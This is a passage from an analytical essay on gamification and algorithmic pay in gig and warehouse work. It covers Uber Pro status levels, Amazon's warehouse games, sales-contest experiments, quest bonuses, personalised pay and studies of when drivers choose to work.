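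This is close to a test that Burawoy's machine shop could not provide, of whether workers will chase a target when they earn nothing for reaching it. The trouser workers did. Fear probably doesn't explain this, since the factory was short of trained staff and explicitly dismissed only one line worker in the whole period, though one jacket worker did call the device a "watchman machine". Novelty alone doesn't explain it either, because workers were still watching their numbers during the researchers' fieldwork, which ran from June 2014 to June 2015 and began about a year and a half after the scanners arrived.

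The study gives much less support to the idea that games turn workers against each other. The screens were hard to read from a distance, and workers didn't discuss their figures. Management had supplied the counter without intending a game, but workers began playing alone, trying to beat their own earlier scores. Ranganathan and Benson call this "auto-gamification".

### Status levels for Uber drivers

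Uber Pro, Uber's scheme for drivers in the United States, goes much further and ties the score to the supply of work. Its terms, last modified in August (Uber, 2026), set out four levels: Blue, Gold, Platinum and Diamond. Drivers earn one point per trip, plus extra points at times and places shown in the app. Points have no cash value and reset to zero every three months.

Points alone are not enough to rise above Blue. Depending on the city, a driver may also need a high enough acceptance rate, star rating and safe-driving score, and a low enough cancellation rate. In the version of the scheme that Uber began introducing in February 2026, which now covers most of the country, the levels unlock the following:

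- Gold drivers earn 5% more per trip than Blue drivers on UberX and other ordinary rides. They also get a larger share of requests that go to one driver alone, and priority when several drivers want the same trip.
- Platinum adds a better chance of pre-booked trips, more ways to limit where trips lead and, for drivers with 2,000 lifetime trips, free online tuition at Arizona State University.
- Diamond puts drivers at the front of the queue at participating airports and gives them faster telephone support.

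The acceptance rate is the share of the last 100 exclusive requests that the driver accepted. An exclusive request is one that the app offers to a single driver, and letting it expire counts as a refusal. Each new request replaces the oldest one, so a refusal usually lowers the rate by one percentage point and affects it until another 100 requests have come in.

How much refusing a trip matters depends on the driver's acceptance rate. New York City, Colorado, Washington state and Oregon still have the original scheme, in which drivers above Blue must keep a rate of at least 75%, or 60% in Denver. Under the 75% rule, a driver at 90% can refuse a bad trip without losing their level, but a driver at exactly 75% can lose it by refusing one. A driver at 40% has no level above Blue to lose and may as well be selective.

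In an invented example of the newer scheme, a Gold driver makes $800 a week in eligible fares at the Blue rate, so the extra 5% is worth $40. The app offers a trip that pays $6 for half an hour in which the driver could normally make $11. Refusing it would save the driver $5. But if refusing also meant losing Gold status for a week, the driver would lose the $40 and so would be $35 better off taking the trip, even though Uber hasn't ordered the driver to accept it.

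Cancellation rules also set a stricter standard for regaining rewards than for keeping them. Uber explains on its public page about the scheme that drivers above Blue lose their rewards at once if they cancel more than 10% of accepted trips, and regain them only when their rate falls to 4% or below. A driver with 11 cancellations in the last 100 trips has to wait for seven of them to drop out of the count, without cancelling any more.

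Uber presents high acceptance as part of good service to riders, who presumably wait less when drivers accept more trips. Uber also stressed, when it announced the changes, that it had lowered the requirements for Gold. But The Rideshare Guy's *Uber Pro Redesigned*, a newsletter for drivers, argues that tying more benefits to acceptance still pressures drivers to take less profitable trips to protect their status. That argument holds for drivers near a threshold. Lower thresholds ease the pressure on drivers who already clear them comfortably, but they also bring in drivers who previously had no level to protect.

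The quarterly reset adds to the pressure. Deterding notes that designers use decaying rewards because people dislike losing what they have, and a driver used to a place at the front of the airport queue risks losing that place every three months.

Allied's management could also change the standard, but its machinists had a union contract and a grievance procedure. Under Uber's terms, the company can change or end the scheme at any time without notice, and its interpretation is final. Drivers can report a missing point within a month, but the scheme gives them no say in what they must do to earn one.

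### Couriers and the right to log on

For food couriers, a level can decide whether they may work at all at a given moment. In June 2026, Uber published the requirements for a new version of Uber Eats Pro in parts of California:

| | Gold | Platinum | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, at least | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| On-time rate, at least | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Cancellation rate, at most | 8% | 5% | 5% |
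| Satisfaction rating, at least | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| Points | 15 | 50 | 400 or 600, by city |

The lowest level, Green, has no requirements. Green and Gold couriers can reserve times to go online up to a week ahead, and Gold couriers can book 24 hours before Green ones. Without a reservation, they can log on only if demand in the area is high enough. Platinum and Diamond couriers can go online anywhere at any time. Couriers at higher levels also get priority for better-paying restaurant orders, though Uber does not guarantee higher earnings.

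Couriers here have to earn the freedom to log on when they choose by accepting at least half of the orders the app sends them. Those who accept fewer have to go back to booking their hours in advance. This freedom is hard to describe as a bonus, because choosing one's own hours is a large part of what platforms offer in place of a wage.

Diamond requires at least eight times as many points as Platinum, with otherwise identical standards, and the only reward that Uber lists as exclusive to it is faster support. This could help show whether couriers are motivated by the material benefits or by the badge itself. If part-time couriers only wanted the material benefits, they should ease off once they have Platinum's 50 points. If many of them continued to 400, the badge would probably be part of their motivation. Full-time couriers would provide weaker evidence, because they might reach 400 just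 by making a living.

### Amazon's warehouse games

Amazon's games have much weaker rewards. Bensinger reported in May 2019 that the company had introduced them at one warehouse in late 2017 and had since extended them to five, from the Seattle suburbs to the Manchester area in England. Robots there brought shelves to workers, who stood still and picked or stowed items. A small screen at the workstation showed each completed task as progress in a simple video game. In MissionRacer a car moved round a track, and in CastleCrafter workers built a castle together. Individuals, teams or whole floors could compete for points and virtual badges.

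Amazon said that the games were optional and that it did not monitor the results or penalise people for not playing. Workers, who spoke anonymously for fear of reprisal, said the games relieved the tedium. One had at times picked nearly 500 items in an hour while racing against colleagues. Employees at several sites said the company had raised the expected rate from 100 items an hour to 300 and later to nearly 400 as robots arrived, though Amazon would not discuss its targets.

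Despite the company's assurance, play may not be voluntary in practice, because Amazon measured everyone's speed and could dismiss or reassign those who fell short. Bensinger notes that people who avoided the games might look slow next to those who played. Suppose 100 pickers each collect 300 items an hour and 30 of them take up a game that raises their pace to 360. The average rises to 318. If the target follows the average, the 70 who ignored the game have to pick 18 more items an hour, even if Amazon never looks at the game scores.

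According to an employee, workers in at least one warehouse also used their high scores in the games to push managers for extra "Swag Bucks", a company currency that buys Amazon-branded goods such as stickers and T-shirts. This was a kind of bargaining, though over merchandise rather than hourly pay.

In March 2021, The Information's *Amazon Expands Effort to ‘Gamify’ Warehouse Work* reported that the programme, by then called FC Games (for "fulfilment centre"), had reached or was about to reach warehouses in at least 20 American states. Players could spend their winnings on virtual pets, including narwhals and dinosaurs. ASI (2021), a trade publisher for the promotional products industry, counted as many as six games and described participation as voluntary. There is little later public reporting on the programme's size, so it is unclear how many warehouses still run it. Amazon has not published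 a comparison of pickers with and without the games, and one worker's rate of 500 items an hour may be due as much to that worker as to MissionRacer.

### Levels and badges in online task work

Freelancers who find jobs through a website don't share a workplace where they can show off their scores, but their clients can see their profiles. Eurofound reports that platforms for online tasks award badges and levels based on performance and ratings, and that this often leads people to work much longer hours to gain higher status. The status may or may not bring better projects.

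That uncertainty makes a badge both powerful and risky. A translator without one may never appear high enough in the search results to get a first job, so it is worth working late or for low pay to earn one. But a badge's value depends on how many rivals have it. The top badge singles out a small group if one translator in ten has it, but if eight in ten do, clients learn little from it and the other two look suspect. Translators may then all be working longer hours just to keep the same position in the market.

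Eurofound sees more promise in rewarding skill. It describes a platform for professional freelancers that opened a learning academy in 2022, with courses and coaching, and gave a select few an official certificate to display as a badge. Unlike Diamond status, the skill is something a freelancer can use elsewhere. But if the platform decides which skills to certify and how few people can have the certificate, it controls how scarce the badge is.

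### A basketball game for salespeople

*Mandatory Fun* (Mollick and Rothbard, 2013) reports the best-known experiment on consent to company games, which took place at a young technology firm that sold discounted deals from local businesses. Mollick and Rothbard took the idea of consent from Burawoy and asked whether a game that management imposes works like one that workers invent.

The researchers emailed 448 salespeople, according to Knowledge at Wharton, and strategy+business' *Forced Fun Is No Fun at All* gives the number in the study as 242. The staff were mostly graduates, with an average age of 25 and about half a year at the firm. *Mandatory Fun* (Rothbard, 2012), a summary for a lecture, describes three conditions. One group played a game, one control group saw a leaderboard on a large screen without any other game elements, and a second control group had neither the game nor the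 leaderboard.

The game lasted 18 days. Professional designers gave it a basketball theme. A sale to a customer who had contacted the company counted as a "layup", and a sale from a cold call counted as a "jump shot", which earned more points. Screens in the office showed each team's progress, and random daily bonuses helped teams that had fallen behind. The winners got champagne. Mollick and Rothbard left out cash because they thought it would lead people to work for the game instead of the job.

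The researchers measured consent by asking players how far they agreed that they had followed the game closely, that they understood its rules and that it was fair. Players who scored high on consent felt better about their work than the control groups did, while those who scored low felt worse. "Our goals are not a game," one sales representative objected. Winning made little difference to how people felt about the contest.

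Consenting players sold no more than the controls, and those who did not consent sold slightly less. Mollick suggested that the salespeople may have been highly motivated already, which is plausible for young staff in a fast-growing firm. In this experiment, consent came with a good mood but not with the extra effort it is supposed to bring the employer.

Even the result on mood is less certain than it looks. The researchers decided who would play the game, but they didn't decide who would consent to it, and people who already liked their jobs may have been more likely to consent. Suppose half the staff are cheerful and rate their mood at 5, the other half are gloomy and rate it at 3, and the game has no effect on anyone. The control groups will average 4. If the cheerful players consent and the gloomy ones don't, those who consent will average 5 and those who don't will average 3, so the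 game will seem to have raised the mood of the first group and lowered that of the second.

Surveys before and after the contest can help with this if the analysis controls for earlier mood. The controls strategy+business lists are how often people played games outside work, how long they had been at the firm and who managed them, and none of these is a good proxy for cheerfulness.

The three statements also measure something weaker than consent in Burawoy's sense. A salesperson could understand the rules, think them fair and still regard the game as childish.

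In a laboratory follow-up, Mollick and Rothbard changed a possible cause of consent instead of just measuring it. About 150 students had to play a game but could choose between a farming theme and one with orcs and wizards. Both versions had the same rules and goals. The researchers then gave some students the theme they had not chosen. Players who got their choice were more willing to embrace the game, while those who didn't reported paying less attention. It's a little unsettling that choosing the theme, but not the rules, was enough to make a compulsory game more acceptable. The effect may not be as strong on a sales floor after six months, since the students could leave when the session ended.

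### When company games lower performance

Some trials have gone worse. strategy+business' *Are we having fun (at work) yet?* (2021) describes research by Wafa Hammedi and colleagues, who designed a contest for a call centre in which the top seller won lottery tickets. Staff answered fewer calls and made fewer sales, and in the week after the game, sales fell by nearly 40%, which is alarming for a method meant to raise them. A before-and-after comparison in one call centre can't rule out an ordinary slow week, and staff may have rushed to close deals while there was a prize.

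Hammedi and colleagues then tried contests in a chain of sports shops, with one of five stores as a control. Employees in the contests were less engaged on the whole and performed worse, but the enthusiastic ones performed slightly better. This result is more favourable to consent than that of the basketball game, but it has the same weakness. It is unclear whether enthusiasm for the contest improved the work or keen workers simply liked contests. In interviews at two telemarketing firms, employees said that games distracted them from their main duties and soured relations with colleagues.

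*Essays on Sales Gamification* (2024), a University of Minnesota doctoral dissertation, also finds clearly negative consequences of certain game elements in data from real sales programmes, and contrasts this with managers' overwhelmingly positive view of them. This may be partly because managers see the winners celebrating but have no comparison group.

### What workers get out of it

Deterding distinguishes two views of gamification. In the first, people respond to information and incentives, so management can steer them by adjusting the points. In the second, people want to become good at something and have some control over it, and a game is a well-designed setting for that. He prefers the second, and cites a large diary study by Teresa Amabile in which a sense of progress in meaningful work improved people's experience of their jobs more than anything else did.

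There is a good case for gamification of this second kind. Repetitive work often gives people no sense of how they are doing, and the trouser workers clearly enjoyed finding out. One worker who had done the same operation for years did not like the job but liked the machine. The Amazon pickers also welcomed a break from monotony. It would be condescending to tell these workers that they were wrong to enjoy it.

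The sales experiments partly support the objection that play loses its appeal once it becomes compulsory, but that is an argument for making games optional. A more serious problem is that the game leaves the job unchanged. Mollick and Rothbard note that older methods of making work more enjoyable changed the tasks themselves, while gamification adds a layer on top of them, which some people call "chocolate-covered broccoli". An employer who could rotate workers between jobs or slow the line may find it cheaper to install a screen with a racing car.

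Output on the trouser lines rose by about an eighth, while the daily wage stayed the same. The workers could follow their own efficiency from one garment to the next, but the screen did not show what the extra trousers were worth to the company.

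## Bonuses, changing pay and prompts to keep working

Uber Pro's levels reward a driver for months of steady work. Platforms also use quicker tools that change what the next hour or even the next trip is worth. A bonus can make the last trip worth far more than the first, and some prompts add no money at all, although most of these tools involve money and so look like plain payment.

| Tool | What the platform records | What it offers | What the worker gives up by stopping |
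|---|---|---|---|
| Quest | Trips completed and time left | A lump sum for a set number of trips before a deadline | The whole bonus, however many trips are done |
| Streak | Whether each trip or day follows on from the last | A bonus for an unbroken run | The run, which starts again from zero |
| Surge pay | Requests and free drivers in each area | A higher fare there for the time being | A rate that may be gone in an hour |
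| Earnings guarantee | Time worked and money earned | A minimum for the period | The guaranteed pay for the remaining hours |
| Earnings-target message | Money earned so far | A reminder that a target is close | The target, and the ordinary fares on the way to it |
| Next-trip offer | Where and when the current trip will end | Another job before this one is over | A job with little unpaid waiting |

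California law guarantees drivers 120% of the local minimum wage, but Dubal (2023) points out in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* that this applies only to "engaged time", which excludes time spent waiting for a request. If the minimum wage is $15, a driver who is online for eight hours and engaged for four is guaranteed $72, or $9 for each hour online.

Messages about earnings targets are also common. Uber constantly reminds drivers how close they are to their earnings goals, according to *The Impact of Behavioral and Economic Drivers on Gig Economy Workers* (Allon, Cohen and Sinchaisri, 2023). Suppose a driver is about to log off with $188 and the app displays a message that $200 is near. The next fare pays the same with or without the message, so if the message keeps the driver working, money alone can't be the reason.

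The next-trip offer is harder to judge because it saves drivers unpaid waiting but also removes the pause between trips, when a tired driver would normally decide whether to go home.

### What a quest is worth

Take a quest that pays $60 for 20 trips by Sunday night. At the start, the bonus works out at $3 a trip. A driver who has done 19 trips gets the full $60 for one more. In general:

Bonus per remaining trip = bonus ÷ trips remaining

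This overstates the value of the offer, because the driver may miss the deadline and get nothing, and may have to sit unpaid between trips. A fuller version is:

Value per remaining trip = (chance of finishing × bonus ÷ trips remaining) − cost of extra waiting

In the invented figures below, a driver who tries to earn the bonus waits an extra 15 minutes for each trip. The driver values an hour at $16, so each extra wait costs $4.

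| Trips left | Bonus ÷ trips left | Chance of finishing | Expected bonus per trip | After waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $3 | 50% | $1.50 | −$2.50 |
| 10 | $6 | 65% | $3.90 | −$0.10 |
| 5 | $12 | 80% | $9.60 | $5.60 |
| 1 | $60 | 95% | $57.00 | $53.00 |

On Monday, this quest isn't worth any extra waiting. By Sunday evening, after the driver has done 15 trips for the ordinary fares, it makes sense to stay out. This doesn't require a habit or a love of games, since someone who cared only about money would do the same and would lose interest in the quest after trip 20.

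The driver also carries the risk of falling short. If 100 drivers accept this quest, 40 finish it and the other 60 average 12 trips each, the platform pays $2,400 and gets 1,520 trips, or $1.58 a trip instead of the advertised $3. Many of those drivers would have made some of the trips anyway.

### Waiting for the last ride

Some drivers suspect that the platform makes the last rides before a bonus harder to get. A driver whom Dubal calls Domingo had done 95 of the 96 rides he needed for a $100 bonus. It was ten at night in a popular area, and he waited 45 minutes for the last ride. He believed that the app was passing him over for drivers further from their bonuses because that was cheaper, though he said there was "no way to verify that". The same complaint came up 28 times in Dubal's interviews and notes between 2020 and 2022.

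The suspicion is reasonable, since a platform that did this would save money. But drivers remember a 45-minute wait for a $100 ride much better than one on an ordinary day, so such waits might seem more common than they are. Settling the question would require using the platform's dispatch records to check whether drivers one trip short of a bonus wait longer than others in the same place at the same time.

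Whatever caused the wait, Domingo stayed because the bonus was worth $100 and 45 minutes of his time, at $16 an hour, cost him $12. He had already budgeted the bonus for that week's groceries.

### Daily targets and streaks in Thailand

*Designing & Sequencing Incentives for Gig Economy Workers* (Sinchaisri, 2026) reports an experiment that directly compared several kinds of bonus on a Thai food-delivery platform. In July and August 2025, the platform rotated weekly offers across 30 regions outside Bangkok. Some offers rewarded hours online and others rewarded completed orders. Riders had to meet the target either on a single day or over a run of days. Some regions got no extra bonus, for comparison.

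On average, the bonuses hardly changed how long riders stayed online. They had more effect on the share of orders riders accepted, which rose by 1.3 percentage points with a daily hours target, 3.2 with a daily orders target, 3.5 with a streak based on hours and 6.2 with a streak based on orders. Sinchaisri gives no margins of error for these figures, so the exact ranking may be wrong, but it makes sense that riders would turn down fewer orders when paid for completing them.

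Under the daily orders bonus, 58.8% of riders who reached the target stopped within three more orders, and more than one in five stopped exactly on it. Some would have stopped around then anyway. But this tendency to stop was much weaker under the streak bonus, where a rider still has the next day's target to meet, which makes streaks attractive to the platform.

In the draft paper *Designing and Sequencing Incentives for Gig Economy Workers*, Sinchaisri also argues that the sequence of bonuses matters. In the ten regions the platform classed as "swing" markets, an order streak raised acceptance by 22.5 points if it followed a week of daily hours bonuses, but lowered it by 0.7 if it followed daily order bonuses. However, the paper's timetable shows that each sequence ran in only one swing region. The comparison is therefore between Nakhon Si Thammarat in July and Prachinburi in August, and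 a local festival or a week of rain could produce much of the difference. Across all 30 regions, the previous week's bonus had no clear effect on orders or acceptance.

### Do drivers work to a target?

The usual economic explanation for why workers keep going is that they compare what the next hour pays with what else they could do with it. The behavioural explanation is that they have an earnings target in mind, such as $200 a day, and ease off once they reach it. A related idea, which Sinchaisri's draft traces to a 1932 paper on maze learning, is that effort rises as a goal gets closer.

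Quests are a poor way to choose between these accounts, because both predict a burst of effort near the end. The accounts differ on what drivers do when hourly earnings rise. Suppose a driver can make $25 an hour on Monday and $40 an hour on Tuesday. The ordinary account predicts that the driver will work longer on Tuesday, while income targeting predicts a shorter day. A driver with a $200 daily target works eight hours on Monday and five on Tuesday, earning $400. Splitting the same 13 hours evenly would earn $422.50, and working more of them on Tuesday would earn more still.

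Taxi drivers have been the main test case in a decades-long dispute among economists, which Allon and colleagues review. In 1997, Colin Camerer and co-authors found that New York cab drivers worked fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour, which suggested that they had a daily income target. Henry Farber, using records of other New York drivers, found signs of the same thing but concluded that they were not robust. In 2011, Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng proposed that drivers have targets for both hours and income, and are most likely to stop when they reach the second of the two. Neil Thakral and Linh Tô found in 2021 that recent earnings strongly affected the decision to stop, even after controlling for hours worked. But in a 2016 study of Uber drivers, Michael Sheldon found that they worked more when pay was higher, and increasingly so as they gained experience. This suggests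 that any income targets they had faded with experience.

It is hard to tell why drivers stop work, partly because earnings and tiredness build up together. A driver who stops after a lucrative shift may have hit a target or may be worn out. Trip records also leave out drivers who looked at the day's pay and stayed at home.

### The evidence from Via

Allon and colleagues had data on those missing drivers. The data covered several thousand drivers at a New York ride-hailing company, which Wharton identifies as Via, from October 2016 to September 2017. Via guaranteed most drivers an hourly rate, even if no passengers appeared, and texted them the next day's rates each evening. The researchers therefore knew what each driver had been offered for every shift, whether or not the driver took it.

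Fewer drivers worked when offered $65 an hour than when offered $45, probably because Via sent its best offers to people who had stopped driving, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. The researchers instead used the offers made to drivers with a similar work record but a different type of vehicle. Separate teams at Via set those rates, so these offers could help distinguish the effect of pay from Via's reasons for offering it.

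The table shows results for drivers of large sport utility vehicles (SUVs), from the study's appendix, *The Impact of Behavioral and Economic Drivers on Gig Workers*. The changes are in percentage points.

| Chance of working the shift | Midday | Evening rush | Late night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 34.3% | 27.7% | 11.7% |
| If the pay offer is 1% higher | +0.079 | +0.078 | +0.031 |
| If earnings so far that day are 1% higher | −0.152 | −0.064 | −0.031 |
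| If hours so far that day are 1% higher | +0.541 | +0.348 | +0.093 |

The evidence partly supports both sides of the taxi dispute. Drivers were more likely to work the next shift if it paid a better rate, but less likely if they had already made good money that day. The rate had a fairly small effect. Raising the evening rate by 10% would lift the chance of working from 27.7% to about 28.5%. At midday, a higher rate brought more drivers out but had no clear effect on how long they stayed.

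The largest figures are for hours already worked. The longer drivers had been working, the more likely they were to carry on, which Allon and colleagues call inertia. This could mean that drivers get caught up in the rhythm of the job, much like Burawoy at his machine, but it could also reflect plans made in advance. A driver who arranges childcare for a whole Tuesday may decide once, at breakfast, to work both midday and evening. The method for isolating the effect of pay does not deal with this problem. The results also do not carry over neatly to whole days. At weekends, higher offers went with fewer SUV drivers turning out.

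Via's drivers also knew their hourly rate in advance, unlike most Uber drivers, so the study offers little evidence about surge pay or quests. In the researchers' simulations, a platform that took these patterns into account could get 22% more driving time for the same money, or the same driving time for 30% less. The second option would presumably mean smaller bonuses for drivers.

### Different pay for the same work

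Via's rates also differed between drivers, because an algorithm set each driver's final offer based on their recent work history and type of vehicle. Dubal uses the term "algorithmic wage discrimination" for paying individuals different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using changing formulas and detailed data on factors such as location, behaviour and demand. The term also covers decisions about who gets which job, since these affect hourly pay as much as the fare does.

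Kala (2025) likens personalised pay to the most extreme form of price discrimination, in which a seller sets a separate price for each customer, as high as that customer will pay. Suppose three drivers would accept the same kind of trip for at least $8, $10 and $12. A platform that must pay everyone the same has to offer $12 to get all three, which costs $36. If it can work out each driver's minimum and pays only that, it spends $30 and keeps the other $6.

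Personalised pay sometimes creates work. Suppose the third trip brings in $14. With equal pay, hiring the third driver means raising everyone's pay from $10 to $12, which adds $16 to the wage bill, so the trip doesn't happen. With personal offers, the platform can pay the third driver $12 and still make a profit. But the first driver now gets $8 instead of $10 because they are willing to work for less.

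Dubal's evidence comes from more than eight years of fieldwork, starting in 2014, with Uber and Lyft drivers who were organising for better conditions, mostly around San Francisco. The drivers reported that not everyone was offered quests and that the amounts varied. One driver said that if the typical surge was 10, "someone else might have 8". Others used group chats to warn each other of "fake" surges, which they thought Uber displayed to draw drivers into an area.

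Many drivers described the work as gambling. Adil, a Syrian refugee who supported a wife and five children, drove in San Francisco for three days at a stretch and slept in his car. By 2016 he could not cover his rent or car payments, but he had seen screenshots of his friends' earnings. They were earning enough, he told Dubal, "so I keep going, maybe I can figure it out". Adil's case resembles Burawoy's account, because the chance of mastering the system keeps him working and turns his attention to his own skill. He also said he would leave the minute he found another job.

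Dubal worked alongside these drivers as an advocate, and drivers who join protests are probably unhappier than most. The definition is also broad enough to include a surge that pays everyone in the same district the same extra amount, which still produces different hourly wages but isn't tailored to what each driver will accept. Dubal discusses a study by Uber's Jonathan Hall and academic co-authors that attributes the gap between male and female drivers' earnings to experience, driving speed, and differences in surge pay and idle time. Pay can vary a lot between drivers without anyone estimating the lowest wage each would accept. Dubal replies that the company designed the pay system that rewards these differences.

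There is some evidence of more personal targeting. WFDD (2023), an American public radio station, reported on two brothers who opened their Uber apps in the same room and saw nearly identical jobs, with slightly better pay for one of them. This was a single pair of drivers, who could only guess at the reason. On a call with investors in February 2024, Uber's chief executive described a focus on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", drawing on drivers' preferences and patterns of behaviour. He did not say that Uber looks for the least each driver will accept. Via's practice is better documented, and its generous offers seem to have gone to people who had stayed away rather than to loyal drivers.

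Dubal proposes a ban on algorithmic wage discrimination, which workers could not waive. According to Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability*, making drivers employees would not be enough, because a company could still personalise any pay above a low minimum wage.

### Uber's pay in Britain

The best data on how changing pay has affected drivers come from Britain. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers between 2016 and 2024. The drivers obtained their records from Uber by using their right to them under data protection law.

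Uber used to charge passengers by time and distance and keep a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, and later extended it across the country. Under this system the passenger's price and the driver's pay varied separately, so Uber's share changed from trip to trip.

| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, counting all time available for work | £22.20 | £19.06 |
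| Pay per hour, counting only pickups and trips | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's revenue per hour of trips, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The hourly figures, adjusted for inflation, compare the year before with the year after and leave out costs such as fuel and insurance. The revenue figures compare longer periods, and the earlier one includes the pandemic. Of 114 drivers who worked throughout the two years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers.

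Uber has said that very high cuts on single trips are "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that its share has been stable for years. The study partly supports this, because the mean share was still 25%. But Uber took larger shares of more expensive trips. If it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share per trip is 25%, but it has kept £17 of the £50, or 34%.

Binns and colleagues caution that their study can't show how much of the fall in pay came from dynamic pricing itself. More drivers had joined, demand may have changed, and people who ask a campaigning organisation to retrieve their data may have had more problems than others.

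They also tested how far past experience could help a driver predict pay. A statistical model trained on trips from 2022 could not predict pay in 2023 at all, but one trained on trips from 2023 explained 89% of the variation in 2024. So the new system had patterns that drivers could perhaps learn in time, but much of what they knew about the old one had become useless.

The change also bears on Burawoy's claim that workers lose sight of the surplus. Under the old system, a driver's weekly statement showed what passengers had paid. Uber then removed those figures and barred drivers from asking passengers, although since the end of 2024 it has shown drivers its average share for the week. These drivers talked constantly about the company's cut, and a bonus game didn't distract them from it. Some concluded that Uber was "robbing us and the customer". One recalled how Uber answered a complaint: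 "you saw the upfront price, you took it, that means you accept it". The driver had consented in the legal sense but plainly hadn't been persuaded.

### What flexible hours are worth

The platforms mainly reply that drivers choose this work because it fits around their lives. After Uber and Lyft settled a case with Massachusetts in 2024, Uber's chief legal officer, Tony West, wrote of giving independent workers benefits "while preserving the flexibility they want". According to company figures cited by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, 96% of Lyft drivers had another job or were students, and 90% of DoorDash couriers spent less than ten hours a week on deliveries.

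But these figures count people, not hours. If 90 couriers work five hours a week and ten work 45, the ten work half of the total hours. A platform can therefore truthfully say that most of its couriers are part-time while relying heavily on the full-time ones.

The economists' case for flexibility is stronger. *The Value of Flexible Work*, a 2019 study of Uber drivers by Keith Chen and co-authors, estimated the lowest pay each driver would accept at different hours. A driver's surplus is their actual pay minus that minimum. A parent might drive for $10 an hour at 2 p.m. but want $40 at 6 p.m., when the children need dinner. If both hours pay $20, working only the first leaves the parent $10 better off than not working, while a fixed shift covering both leaves them $10 worse off. The study found that drivers got more than twice the surplus they would have had under less flexible arrangements.

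That is a large benefit, which critics of the platforms should take seriously, but it depends on paying drivers more than the minimum they would accept. A platform that could estimate the parent's minimum as well as the economists did could offer $11 at 2 p.m. and keep $9 of the $10 the parent would otherwise gain. Personalised pay could therefore take away most of what choosing their own hours is worth to drivers, even if they remained entirely free to choose them.

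Weil (2026), in *The Dangerous Myth of Flexibility*, agrees that people like to control when they work but argues that Uber and Lyft have turned this into a myth that mainly benefits the companies. Weil was the lead expert witness for Massachusetts in the case over whether drivers were employees, and had to explain to the court how the two companies made their money. This role gave him access to internal company data that academics almost never see. But he was a witness for one side, and his article covers only what he said publicly at the trial, so other researchers can't check his conclusions against the full records.

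The value of flexibility depends on whether workers can afford to use it. Between October 2023 and June 2024, the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism interviewed dozens of delivery riders and drivers. *When apps are gamified, workers rarely win* (Ilagan, 2024) reports that the benefits were undeniable for people earning extra money in their spare time, but that the apps had become the main source of income for many Filipinos. The day before her interview, a GrabFood rider named Lara made 22 deliveries and earned 1,372 pesos in fares, a 200-peso bonus for the number of trips and a 20-peso tip.

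Lara had joined partly because she liked the idea of not having a boss. Her total of 1,592 pesos was more than two and a half times Manila's minimum daily wage of 610, but she still had to pay for fuel, food and maintenance. Riders who beat the minimum wage complained of working 12 to 15 hours to do it. Over 15 hours, 1,592 pesos comes to 106 an hour before costs, compared with 76 for someone who earns the minimum in eight hours.

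### Piece rates at a windshield company

Paying by results can be good for workers. The standard example is Edward Lazear's 2000 study of Safelite, an American company that replaces car windshields. In the mid-1990s Safelite moved its installers from hourly wages to a rate per windshield, with a guaranteed minimum. Output per worker rose by 44%. About half of this came from the same people working faster, and the rest mostly from changes in who joined and who stayed. Pay rose by roughly 10%, so the company's labour cost per windshield fell by about a quarter.

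Safelite's results are good evidence that money motivates people, and any explanation based on consent has to allow for that. They are weaker evidence about quests and changing fares. The installers knew the rate for each job and had a wage to fall back on if work was slow. They could also raise their output by working faster, whereas Domingo could only wait for his 96th ride.

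## Small choices and the promise of being your own boss

Most decisions a driver makes in a shift have no bonus attached. The driver decides whether to take a request, which way to go, whether to chat, where to wait afterwards and when to go home. Lindsey Cameron, a management researcher at the Wharton School who also drove part-time for Uber for three years, argues that these decisions build commitment by themselves. She says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling?* that a driver who completes only a dozen rides in a shift will have more than a hundred interactions with the software.

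### One offer on the screen

Purcell and Brook (2022), in *At Least I'm My Own Boss!*, use studies from before 2020 to describe how Uber drivers received trip requests. Drivers had only seconds to answer and did not know the destination, so they could not tell whether the trip would last five minutes or an hour. They also could not see why the app had picked them or what it would offer next.

Accepting a request committed the driver to the trip, whatever its length. The driver could decline and wait for a better request, but Uber could deactivate drivers who declined too many. Sophia Galière, a French management researcher, describes how food delivery apps track couriers' refusals and cancellations in real time, and how this record affects their chances of getting new orders. Workers rarely know how much each answer will affect later offers.

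In an invented example, two-thirds of requests are short trips that pay $6 and take 20 minutes, including the drive to the passenger. The rest pay $27 and take 50 minutes. A driver who can't tell them apart and accepts everything makes $13 per half-hour on average, or $26 an hour. If the app showed the destination, the driver could decline short trips until a long one came up. With an average of two refusals, each taking two minutes, the driver would make $27 in 54 minutes, or $30 an hour. Concealing the destination therefore costs the driver $4 an hour, even though the driver is just as free to decline. It also helps passengers who want short trips, since drivers can't screen out their requests.

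Cameron, Conzon and Lam (2025) note in *Selling the self* that some platforms' loyalty schemes may reward drivers by showing them the passenger's destination. A self-employed removal firm would ask where the furniture was going before agreeing to a job.

### Constant and confined choices

Cameron's argument in "The Making of the 'Good Bad' Job" (2024) is based on seven years of research on ride-hailing, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Micro-Choices and Games Motivate Gig Workers*, and she drew on interviews and her own driving. For an earlier paper on how drivers find meaning in the work, she interviewed 63 drivers over five years, Knowledge at Wharton reports.

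She calls the drivers' choices "constant and confined". They are constant because the software divides each ride into very small tasks, many of which require a decision, and confined because the platform sets the options. A driver can follow Uber's directions or those of Waze, a rival navigation app, but can't propose a different fare. Cameron (2023) reports in *Remanufacturing consent*, a summary of a talk on the project, that such finely divided and closely monitored work allowed drivers to choose more often, although other researchers had expected it to stifle discretion.

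Drivers used these choices in opposite ways. Some followed the app's rules and suggestions closely, hoping to benefit. Others tried to manipulate it by switching it off and on, turning down several rides in a row to push up the surge price, or using software to fake their location. Cameron found that both groups could come to see themselves as skilled. Drivers who follow the rules can attribute a good week to knowing how the job should be done, and those who bend them to their own cunning. Both groups stay online, which is one of the company's main aims.

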